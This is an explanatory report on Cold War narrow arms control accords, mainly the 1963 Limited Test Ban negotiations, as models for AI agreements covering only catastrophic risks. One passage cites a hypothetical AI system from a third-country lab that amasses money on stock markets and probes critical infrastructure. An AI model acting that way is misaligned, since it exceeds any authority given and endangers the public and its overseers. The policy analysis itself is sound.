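# Single-issue arms control accords as models for AI agreements limited to catastrophic risks

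## What single-issue accords are and why they are proposed for AI

A single-issue accord, or narrow accord, binds its parties on one activity, place or procedure and does not address the rest of their rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several between 1963 and 1972, during an arms race that neither was willing to stop. They include the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Hotline Agreement (both 1963), the weapons clause of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) and the Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972). Some people who worry about AI disasters look to these accords as models, because the United States today refuses international control of AI about as flatly as the Soviet Union once refused it for nuclear weapons.

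### The broad plans that failed

The United States and the Soviet Union spent the seventeen years before 1963 on plans for much broader arrangements, which would cover many weapons or activities at once, usually with an international body or inspections. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, every country would hand over its dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, which would control the raw materials and run any activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its weapons once the authority was working. The Soviet Union rejected it.

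Scholars still differ about why the plan failed. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) surveys 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports two explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow took the plan for an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Moscow's suspicion is understandable, since the Soviet Union would have stopped before building a bomb, while the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to build one.

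The proposal for general and complete disarmament was even larger in scope. In September 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts in Geneva in 1962 but could not agree on inspection. The United States wanted to check the weapons each side still kept, but the Soviet Union would only let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed and regarded anything more as espionage.

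The comprehensive test ban, which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated from 1958, would have ended all nuclear test explosions. Seismologists had trouble telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for inspections on Soviet soil. By early 1963 it wanted about seven a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three, and they never agreed on a number.

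Breadth does not clearly explain why all three plans failed. The proposed test ban covered a single activity, test explosions, and was broad only in applying everywhere a state could test. It failed because of a dispute over foreign inspectors. An accord can therefore be broad or narrow in different ways, such as in the activities it covers or the places where it applies.

### What makes an accord narrow

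An accord counts as single-issue because of its *subject* alone, which is the activity, place or procedure it covers. Three other properties tend to get lumped together with the subject, but they can vary freely. The *obligation* is what each party must do or stop doing, and how firmly. International law may bind the parties, or they may have made only a political commitment, which is a statement of intent without legal force. The *parties* are the states that join. The *institutions* are any bodies, inspectorates or regular meetings the agreement creates.

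A narrow accord can still be deep, meaning that it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted anyway. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a pact on one subject, AI far more capable than any human, that would demand more of states than almost any arms control treaty has. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers such systems a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use today's safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds sanctions against states that go ahead regardless. If all else failed, the parties would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations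 against the facilities involved.

The opposite combination, broad scope with very little depth, appears in Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The article covers disarmament, including general and complete disarmament. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, points out that it requires the parties only to pursue effective measures, not to conclude any, and lists no specific reductions. Following the scholar Matthew Harries, he reads the wording as a way to make second-class status easier for the non-nuclear states to accept. Article VI is still legally binding, so an agreement's legal force is also separate from its depth.

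A narrow agreement can be legally binding or informal, as the historical cases in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* show. Lamberth and Scharre compare many such cases and conclude that legal status seems to make little difference to whether an agreement works. States violated binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts exports of certain missiles, has had some success. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply because they fear retaliation in kind, and that a formal text mainly helps states agree on what they expect of each other. They base these conclusions on selected examples and do not count how often each kind of agreement succeeds.

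People also confuse narrow accords with bilateral ones. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is easier when fewer parties are necessary, and that this helped during the Cold War, when only two governments really had to agree. That advantage doesn't depend on a simple subject, since the two superpowers concluded several treaties with very complicated rules about missiles. A recent AI proposal in the Substack newsletter logogram, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, lists "bilateral", "narrow in scope" and "communication-only and voluntary" as separate principles and gives a reason for each. It favors a bilateral channel, for example, because two parties can coordinate more easily and have fewer competing agendas.

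The term "single-issue" describes only the text of an accord, which may depend on a wider political bargain. Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes the 1963 test ban as resting on an unwritten bargain over Germany, in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin in peace.

### The four accords

US law distinguishes treaties from executive agreements. The President may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present consent. An executive agreement also binds the country internationally, but the President concludes it without that vote. In the last column, national technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, used to check on the other side without entering its territory.

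| Accord | Signed; parties | What it bound | What it left out | US legal form | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline Agreement | June 1963; United States and Soviet Union | Keeping a direct communications link between the two governments | All weapons; any duty to use the link in a given crisis | Executive agreement | None needed: each side can test the line |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963; United States, Soviet Union and Britain, then open to all states | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Most underground tests; making and stockpiling weapons | Treaty | National technical means |
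| Outer Space Treaty, weapons clause (Article IV) | January 1967; United States, Soviet Union and Britain, open to all states | Placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space; military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies | Missiles that pass through space; conventional weapons in orbit; military satellites | Treaty | Reciprocal visits to stations on the Moon; national technical means for orbit |
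| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972; United States and Soviet Union | How warships and military aircraft behave near each other on and over the high seas | Fleet sizes, armament and where ships may sail | Executive agreement | Direct observation at sea; reports and regular meetings between the navies |

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements that control the development, production, fielding or use of weapons or particular weapon features. The Hotline Agreement falls outside that definition, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement is a borderline case. Both are better described as confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding without limiting weapons. An AI agreement could follow either pattern, but a duty to warn a rival about an accident is much less demanding than a duty to stop building something.

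### What an AI agreement would cover

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models. Hatz follows common usage in defining it as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Dangerous capabilities would include helping an amateur make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks.

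*Training compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and in training a computer runs text or other data through them and corrects them bit by bit. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

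$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Many proposals would limit or monitor this number, as the MIRI agreement would. Calculation on that scale takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are physical and can be measured. Several works in Hatz's survey compare controlling chips to controlling the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. However, compute is a measure of effort, and it measures danger only indirectly. Better methods get the same ability from less calculation, so a fixed limit gradually lets more dangerous models through.

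A *catastrophe-only AI agreement* is a proposed accord between states covering only AI risks of mass death, strategic crisis or loss of human control. It would not cover copyright, jobs, censorship or the protection of children. It differs from the Cold War accords, which covered actions that a general or a ship's captain would know he was taking, such as setting off a bomb in the air or steering across another ship's bow. "Catastrophic risk" describes an outcome, so negotiators would still have to decide which activity leading to it the accord should cover. The MIRI proposal has a single purpose but would affect most of the frontier AI industry.

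Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban targets a purpose, whatever the size of the model. Lamberth and Scharre describe a precedent in the ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers designed to blind, regardless of technical details such as power, so its drafters did not have to predict the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means and obliges them to prevent anyone from developing them on their territory. Amodei's ban would therefore add something mainly if it spelled out what governments must do about the models their companies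 release.

### The sovereignty argument

The United States wants no outside say over its AI industry, so why would it sign any agreement on AI? In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI policy must be local because it has to serve particular people, that central bureaucracies hold back adoption, and that control in the name of safety can turn into tyranny. He warned other countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

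The sovereignty argument supports an option between those two. International control would let people a country did not appoint make decisions about its AI industry, and a government that expects to gain from AI will refuse that. But some AI disasters would reach the country wherever they began. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a commentary critical of Kratsios, gives the example of a pandemic from a novel pathogen that someone abroad had made with AI's help. Guarding sovereignty would not protect a country from that. If a rival's promise to do one particular thing would lower the danger, a government could make the same promise in return out of self-interest. Its own officials would carry out the duty, and it would keep control of every other decision about AI.

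Some evidence suggests that Washington distinguishes between the two kinds of request. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) covers remarks by Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official. The administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks, but it sees "potential benefits" in collaborating on some issues and is talking with allies about joint responses to certain security threats. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI, as Revell reported in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (2026). Kratsios repeated the point to the Security Council the next day, but he also supported international dialogue on emerging technologies, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN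 Security Council*. A day later, Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping for talks with AI on the agenda, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

None of this means accepting an obligation. Helberg was speaking of allies, and talks are not binding. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios also raised an objection that is harder to answer than the one about sovereignty. He called it a mistake to focus AI policy on "safety and speculative risks", and a catastrophe-only agreement covers the risks he had in mind. A government that thinks a danger is imaginary has no self-interested reason to give up anything, however small, for protection from it.

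China's position is different, at least in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, and The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that China's ambassador called in the Security Council for closer cross-border cooperation. Being open to oversight in principle does not mean agreeing to admit inspectors to a data centre. Trump says the United States leads China in AI "by a lot". If he is right, even an accord that only capped training compute might freeze that lead, and Beijing could object to it for the same reason that Boudreaux and colleagues find behind the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan in 1946.

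The argument is strongest for accords that require governments to communicate. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" between the United States and China, modeled on the hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement built around it. In the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to warn each other of nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches. The article gives two examples of when an AI agreement might help. An American autonomous weapon might lose contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States would want China to know that nobody ordered whatever the weapon did next. Or China might learn that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country had begun amassing money on the stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Neither government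 would need to open its laboratories to inspection to share this information.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren look to a closer precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They find that the two countries can sustain such dialogues when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

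## Dropping the disputed part: the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

A carve-out leaves a disputed part of a subject out of an agreement so that the parties can agree on the rest. For almost five years, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued about how to verify a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space, under water and underground. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the office responsible for such talks, attributes their failure to agree to one problem, verifying a ban on underground tests. In July 1963 the three governments left underground tests out and settled the rest in ten days.

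### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The public wanted a test ban mainly because of fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the air scatter over long distances. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one crew member's death. The National Security Archive (2003) cites a tentative estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

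Atmospheric tests are hard to hide because they leave debris that other countries can collect, so only underground tests could pass for earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study what instruments could detect. They concluded that 170 monitoring stations, or control posts, would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They didn't settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a team should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The three governments nevertheless suspended testing and began negotiating that October.

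Within three months the Americans had lost confidence in the Geneva report. Air Force analysts studied a new series of underground tests in Nevada and concluded that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and that these were harder to tell from bombs. The Soviet delegates challenged the new numbers and refused to reopen the technical question. The National Security Archive notes that they were right to challenge the numbers, because the analysts had overestimated the number of earthquakes "by a significant factor". But the Air Force kept the work so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

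A second technical worry, that underground tests could be muffled, was harder to dismiss. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground much less. In theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could be made to look like half a kiloton. President Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors of that size a year. Digging the cavity would have been hard, since even a 10-kiloton test needed a hole of about a million cubic metres.

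*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach about AI, uses the cavity to show how real science can serve a political argument. Opponents of a ban assumed that evasion would be easy and treated any remaining chance of it as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be and what a country would risk by cheating. Seismologists could estimate the chance of missing a test, but they could not say how large a chance a government should accept.

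### Three inspections or seven

The American numbers did start from a formula of one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation in Geneva, explained the rule in a letter to his superior (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists put the unidentified tremors at no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Washington set a ceiling of 20. After new research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer of these tremors than the Americans had believed, Washington came down to between eight and ten. By early 1963, according to Daley, it was asking for seven.

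Moscow offered three inspections a year in July 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three in December 1962. It did not derive these numbers from a formula. Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering it only to reach agreement. He also believed that he was meeting an American request, because his diplomats had reported that Dean would accept two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had hoped for some movement from the Soviet side and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Dean insisted that he had answered "emphatically no" when his Soviet counterpart proposed two or three.

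Dean's interpreter supported his account, but the Soviet grievance may have had another source. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records a claim by the Soviet journalist Zhukov to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Zhukov said that Kennedy's science adviser had told him two or three inspections would be enough. When Kennedy turned the offer down, Soviet leaders "felt that they had been hoodwinked". In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. Kennedy had by then authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not discuss any number above three.

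Neither three nor seven inspections a year would come close to guaranteeing that inspectors found a secret test. If there were 60 unidentified tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 1-in-20 chance of reaching the right place with three visits and about a 1-in-9 chance with seven. Intelligence reports would improve those odds, and even a modest risk of being caught might deter a cheat. Dean also thought that a small quota would shrink in practice. He argued that with only two or three visits to last twelve months, the inspecting side would never dare use its last one, and after the first it would debate endlessly whether to use another.

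Domestic politics explains the gap better. Kennedy needed the Senate's approval, but conservative Republicans there wanted an ironclad verification system. He also could not count on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, and a treaty would fail if they testified against it. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

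Agreeing on the number of inspections would not have ended the dispute, because Khrushchev wanted them only in earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that a tremor outside those zones would be the most suspicious kind, but conceded that it might occur next to a sensitive military site.

### The partial ban that both sides kept refusing

The idea of excluding underground tests came up soon after the talks began. In January 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the American bombs, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground until someone solved the verification problem. Secretary of State Dulles refused, because the Soviets could then walk out and blame the United States. But that April, with the talks stuck over a Soviet demand for a veto on inspections, Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude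 of 50 kilometres. Khrushchev rejected it and insisted on a comprehensive ban. In the same exchange he suggested agreeing on a fixed number of inspections a year, which started the argument over how many there should be.

In 1960 the two sides nearly agreed on a different exemption. The United States proposed banning every test that instruments could reliably detect, leaving out only underground tests below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that the parties also suspend the smaller tests while their scientists worked together on better detection. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the remaining points at a summit in Paris in May. Two weeks before the summit, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the meeting collapsed.

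The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors, and Khrushchev, in the middle of a test series, turned it down. In November the Soviet government proposed a ban in three environments, with a halt to underground tests until the parties had a control system, but the United States and Britain rejected it. On 27 August 1962 they proposed two complete drafts, a comprehensive treaty with inspections and a three-environment treaty without them. The Soviet government quickly refused both.

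The November 1961 proposal shows that the two sides disagreed about underground testing. Both were willing to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, and knew that such a ban needed no inspectors. But the Soviet Union wanted underground tests to stop in the meantime without inspections, while the United States wanted either to inspect or to go on testing. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty would work only when one side accepted that they would continue.

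### Khrushchev changes his mind

In a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the three governments would meet in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states held off. The promise put little constraint on him because, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, which a Pentagon officer wrote that summer, the United States would not be ready for another atmospheric series until mid-1964 and expected the Soviet Union to begin one soon.

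Officials in Washington expected little from Moscow. At a planning meeting on 13 June they spent most of their time on a pact against spreading nuclear weapons. The Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson raised the partial test ban, but some doubted it would help stop the spread. Thompson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already discussed the idea with the Soviet ambassador, telling him that the United States was ahead in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could catch up under a treaty that banned only atmospheric tests.

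On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban tests "in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water". He blamed the West for blocking a complete ban, but this time he did not ask for a halt to underground tests. He also proposed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but his wording was so vague that the State Department could not tell whether he would accept the test ban without it.

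Historians and intelligence analysts have offered several explanations for the change, none of which concerns seismology. Cameron argues that failure in the Cuban missile crisis had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was not working. The CIA thought at the time that he wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, isolate China, and calm Europe enough to cut his defence budget. China probably affected the timing, since talks with a Chinese delegation in Moscow that July went very badly.

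### Ten days in Moscow

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, his science minister. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department*, Hailsham was to agree to whatever the Americans and the Soviets agreed. On 15 July the two envoys met Khrushchev in his Kremlin office for more than three hours. Harriman reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would not accept even one. When Harriman assured him that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

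Harriman said that the President still preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept one covering three environments as a first step. That settled the main question on the first afternoon. The negotiators still had to deal with everything each side had hoped to attach to the treaty.

The Soviet draft named France as an original party. Harriman and Hailsham could not speak for France, and Khrushchev dropped the reference. He pressed harder for the non-aggression pact, which NATO governments disliked because it might seem to recognise East Germany and accept Germany's division. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, raised the pact again on 17 July and warned that the optimism of the daily press statements would depend on progress toward it. Harriman and Hailsham answered that they had to consult their allies. Harriman had already concluded, as the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial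 Note* quotes him, that Khrushchev was "ready to go ahead" without the pact. The Soviet side got only a mention of it in the closing communiqué.

The Americans also wanted to add an article permitting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use them for public works such as a new Panama Canal. A White House aide had pointed out in June that digging a canal would take dozens or hundreds of explosions, which was hard to reconcile with a test ban. The article might still have won votes in Congress, but Khrushchev thought that world opinion would not understand a test ban that permitted explosions. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records that Harriman called a right to withdraw from the treaty "absolutely essential" and said the United States could probably give up peaceful explosions if Gromyko accepted it. When Gromyko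 asked whether the Senate might object to a treaty without that right, Harriman said this was an understatement.

The delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations to the Moscow Nuclear Test* (1963) describes the talks as dealing with the end of nuclear tests "and other questions", and Khrushchev's wider agenda received little more than that mention. Besides the non-aggression pact, he had given up a freeze on military budgets and control posts against surprise attack, and had accepted that American underground tests would continue. The Western governments had given up peaceful explosions and the inspected, comprehensive ban they had sought since 1958.

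### The text

Article I requires each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The words "or any other nuclear explosion" came from the bargain over peaceful uses. Without them, a state could have tested a bomb in the open air and claimed that the explosion was for civil engineering.

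The article contains no express exemption for underground tests. It mentions them only to keep open the possibility of a later treaty banning all tests, including those underground. Underground tests fall under its ban on explosions in "any other environment", which applies only if radioactive debris turns up outside the territory of the state that carried out the test. The treaty therefore allows all other underground tests, with no limit on size or number. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* likewise summarises the rule as allowing a state to test underground as long as the debris stays within its territory.

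The rule on debris sets no minimum amount, so on a strict reading any detectable trace across a border is a breach. Underground tests sometimes vent gas and particles through cracks. A National Security Archive collection (2013) documents American and Soviet tests that vented across borders after 1963. The two governments mostly avoided criticising each other in public over these incidents. The treaty also forbids parties to take part in anyone else's banned tests, and State Department officials worried that secret Pentagon programmes to monitor French atmospheric tests might violate it.

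Article IV lets a party leave on three months' notice if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. Harriman had wanted the clause to mention nuclear explosions by others, by which Washington mainly meant China. Gromyko refused, perhaps to avoid the impression that the United States was pressing him to act against the Chinese. "Related to the subject matter" could only mean nuclear explosions anyway, so the Americans could apply it to China and the Soviets to France.

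### The price of ratification

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could stay ahead only through energetic testing "in all environments". In August they endorsed the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, constant readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better means of monitoring foreign tests. Carl Kaysen, a White House official who had been in Moscow with Harriman, later called these conditions a "high price". The readiness programme alone, with its ships, aircraft and staff, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

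The Chiefs still saw drawbacks, since they believed that the Soviet Union led in very large bombs and feared that "euphoria" would weaken Western vigilance. They thought the advantages outweighed these drawbacks, partly because they expected the treaty to deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing. Edward Teller, a physicist who had directed one of the two weapons laboratories, campaigned against ratification along with the Republican far right. According to Cameron, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara urged senators to support the treaty because the ban could increase American nuclear superiority, as the United States was better at testing underground.

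The Senate consented on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the necessary two thirds. The safeguards accounted for some of that margin by committing the United States to carry out the underground testing that the treaty still allowed. Moscow may have felt cheated. The Pentagon officer's memorandum on the run-up to the talks mentions a possible hint from Thompson to the Soviet ambassador that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. The officer had conflicting records of whether Thompson had said this. If he had, the officer thought, the Soviets "must view the safeguards problem as a low blow".

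### Why France and China refused

Neither France nor China signed, because both still needed the tests that the three older nuclear powers were ready to give up. France had tested its first bombs only recently, and China had not yet tested any. Kennedy tried to win French agreement by writing to President Charles de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, which amounted to an offer of help with weapons design. De Gaulle answered that any such help would come with conditions on how France could use its weapons, and that this would be "incompatible with sovereignty". France and China both went on to test in the atmosphere.

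Kennedy cared more about China. His advisers thought that a treaty would increase the pressure on Beijing to stop its nuclear weapons program, or at least isolate it, and they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if China went ahead. Some intelligence officials doubted that the pressure would work. Ray Cline of the CIA had warned in October 1962 that Moscow was unlikely to have the leverage to change China's plans.

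Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would cooperate against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev would not say. At the first meeting he looked around the table, asked where the Chinese were, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He also argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. The Soviet government still saw some use for the treaty against its former ally. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that it would help call Beijing to account when China held its first test. The Chinese leadership saw the treaty as a move against China and an example of superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

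### Did leaving out underground tests make the treaty possible?

The main evidence that dropping underground tests made the treaty possible is the speed of the talks. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections, and the Senate would not have accepted a comprehensive ban without any, so a comprehensive treaty was impossible that month. Once the parties set underground tests aside, they no longer had to agree on inspections, and Harriman and Gromyko agreed on a text within days.

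But the same exclusion had been available since April 1959, and one side or the other had rejected some version of it at least four times, so it cannot have been enough to produce a treaty. Khrushchev also had to want an agreement, and the crises over Cuba and China seem to have done more to persuade him than any change in the drafts. Both governments also saw advantages in continuing to test underground. Thompson told the Soviet ambassador that underground testing would let the Soviet Union catch up, while McNamara told the Senate that it would let the United States pull further ahead. They could not both have been right, but each government could support a treaty that it expected to favour its own laboratories.

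Critics usually object that the negotiators removed the part that mattered most. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, writes that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race" because it allowed underground testing. The National Security Archive goes further, saying that the treaty helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. Khrushchev had told Harriman much the same on the first day of the talks, saying that both sides could go on producing weapons and that the ban would only satisfy people that nobody was contaminating the air any longer.

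How serious the objection is depends on what the treaty was for. People who feared fallout lost very little when underground tests were excluded, because a well-contained underground test produces none outside the test site. People who wanted to stop other countries from building a bomb got less, since a new nuclear power could also test underground, though at greater expense. Macmillan had made that point against a partial ban in 1959. For anyone who wanted to end the arms race, the exclusion removed nearly all of the treaty's value. Underground tests were excluded partly because an inflated count of Soviet earthquakes had made a comprehensive ban look harder to verify than it was. After the count was corrected in 1962, the United States demanded fewer inspections, but the two sides still didn't reach a deal, so better seismology alone would probably not have saved the comprehensive ban.

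### What an AI carve-out would leave out

An AI agreement built the same way would leave out whatever a government could check only by looking inside its rival's laboratories. In Daley's example, the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing. These declarations would warn each side of what the other was doing, but they would not cap anything, and a cap is the first thing this kind of agreement would drop. Daley thinks even warning is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

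An AI agreement would probably also have to leave out the content of training runs. A rival can often find a large data centre from the outside, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the purpose of a particular run could also learn how the laboratory works and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing. Governments would resist that for the same reason Khrushchev resisted inspectors. An agreement might therefore cover whether a run takes place and how large it is, but not its purpose.

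Some activities would fall outside the agreement because they never appear as a large declared training run. A laboratory can use more efficient methods or split a run among several companies or countries. It can also improve a finished model without new training by letting it reason for longer when people use it.

These exclusions would leave more of the danger unaddressed than the one in 1963 did. Underground testing, the disputed part of the test ban, happened to cause little of the fallout that the public feared, so negotiators could leave it out of the treaty and still deal with the fallout. Training below a threshold is different, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer used a declared run or a cheaper method that the agreement left out.

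## Checking compliance without inspectors

Verification means finding out whether the other side is keeping an agreement. A state can do part of this alone, with satellites and other "national technical means." That term entered treaties in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first limits on long-range missiles, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. For the rest, a state needs the other side to help, for example by admitting inspectors or honestly listing what it owns.

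No method catches every violation, so each government has to decide how much checking is enough. In the 1970s American officials called verification *adequate* if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. Verification could miss one extra missile and still meet that standard. The number of extra missiles that would matter is partly a political question, as was the number of inspections in 1963.

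### Why inspectors see too much

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though a limit would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. The paper argues that states refuse because the inspectors would learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

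The model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either makes an offer on the issue in dispute or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state chooses whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to start arming. An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. The watching state has some chance of detecting the attempt before it succeeds, and monitors inside the country raise that chance. If the attempt succeeds, the newly armed state can demand more from then on.

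Under a deal, the watching state rewards restraint with better offers and withdraws them if it catches the other state arming. The reward is enough to prevent cheating if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda G$$

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be armed than caught, *k* is the cost of arming, and δ, which is just below 1, discounts later rounds. The left side is the cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. A higher τ raises the left side, so the deal holds only if τ reaches a minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

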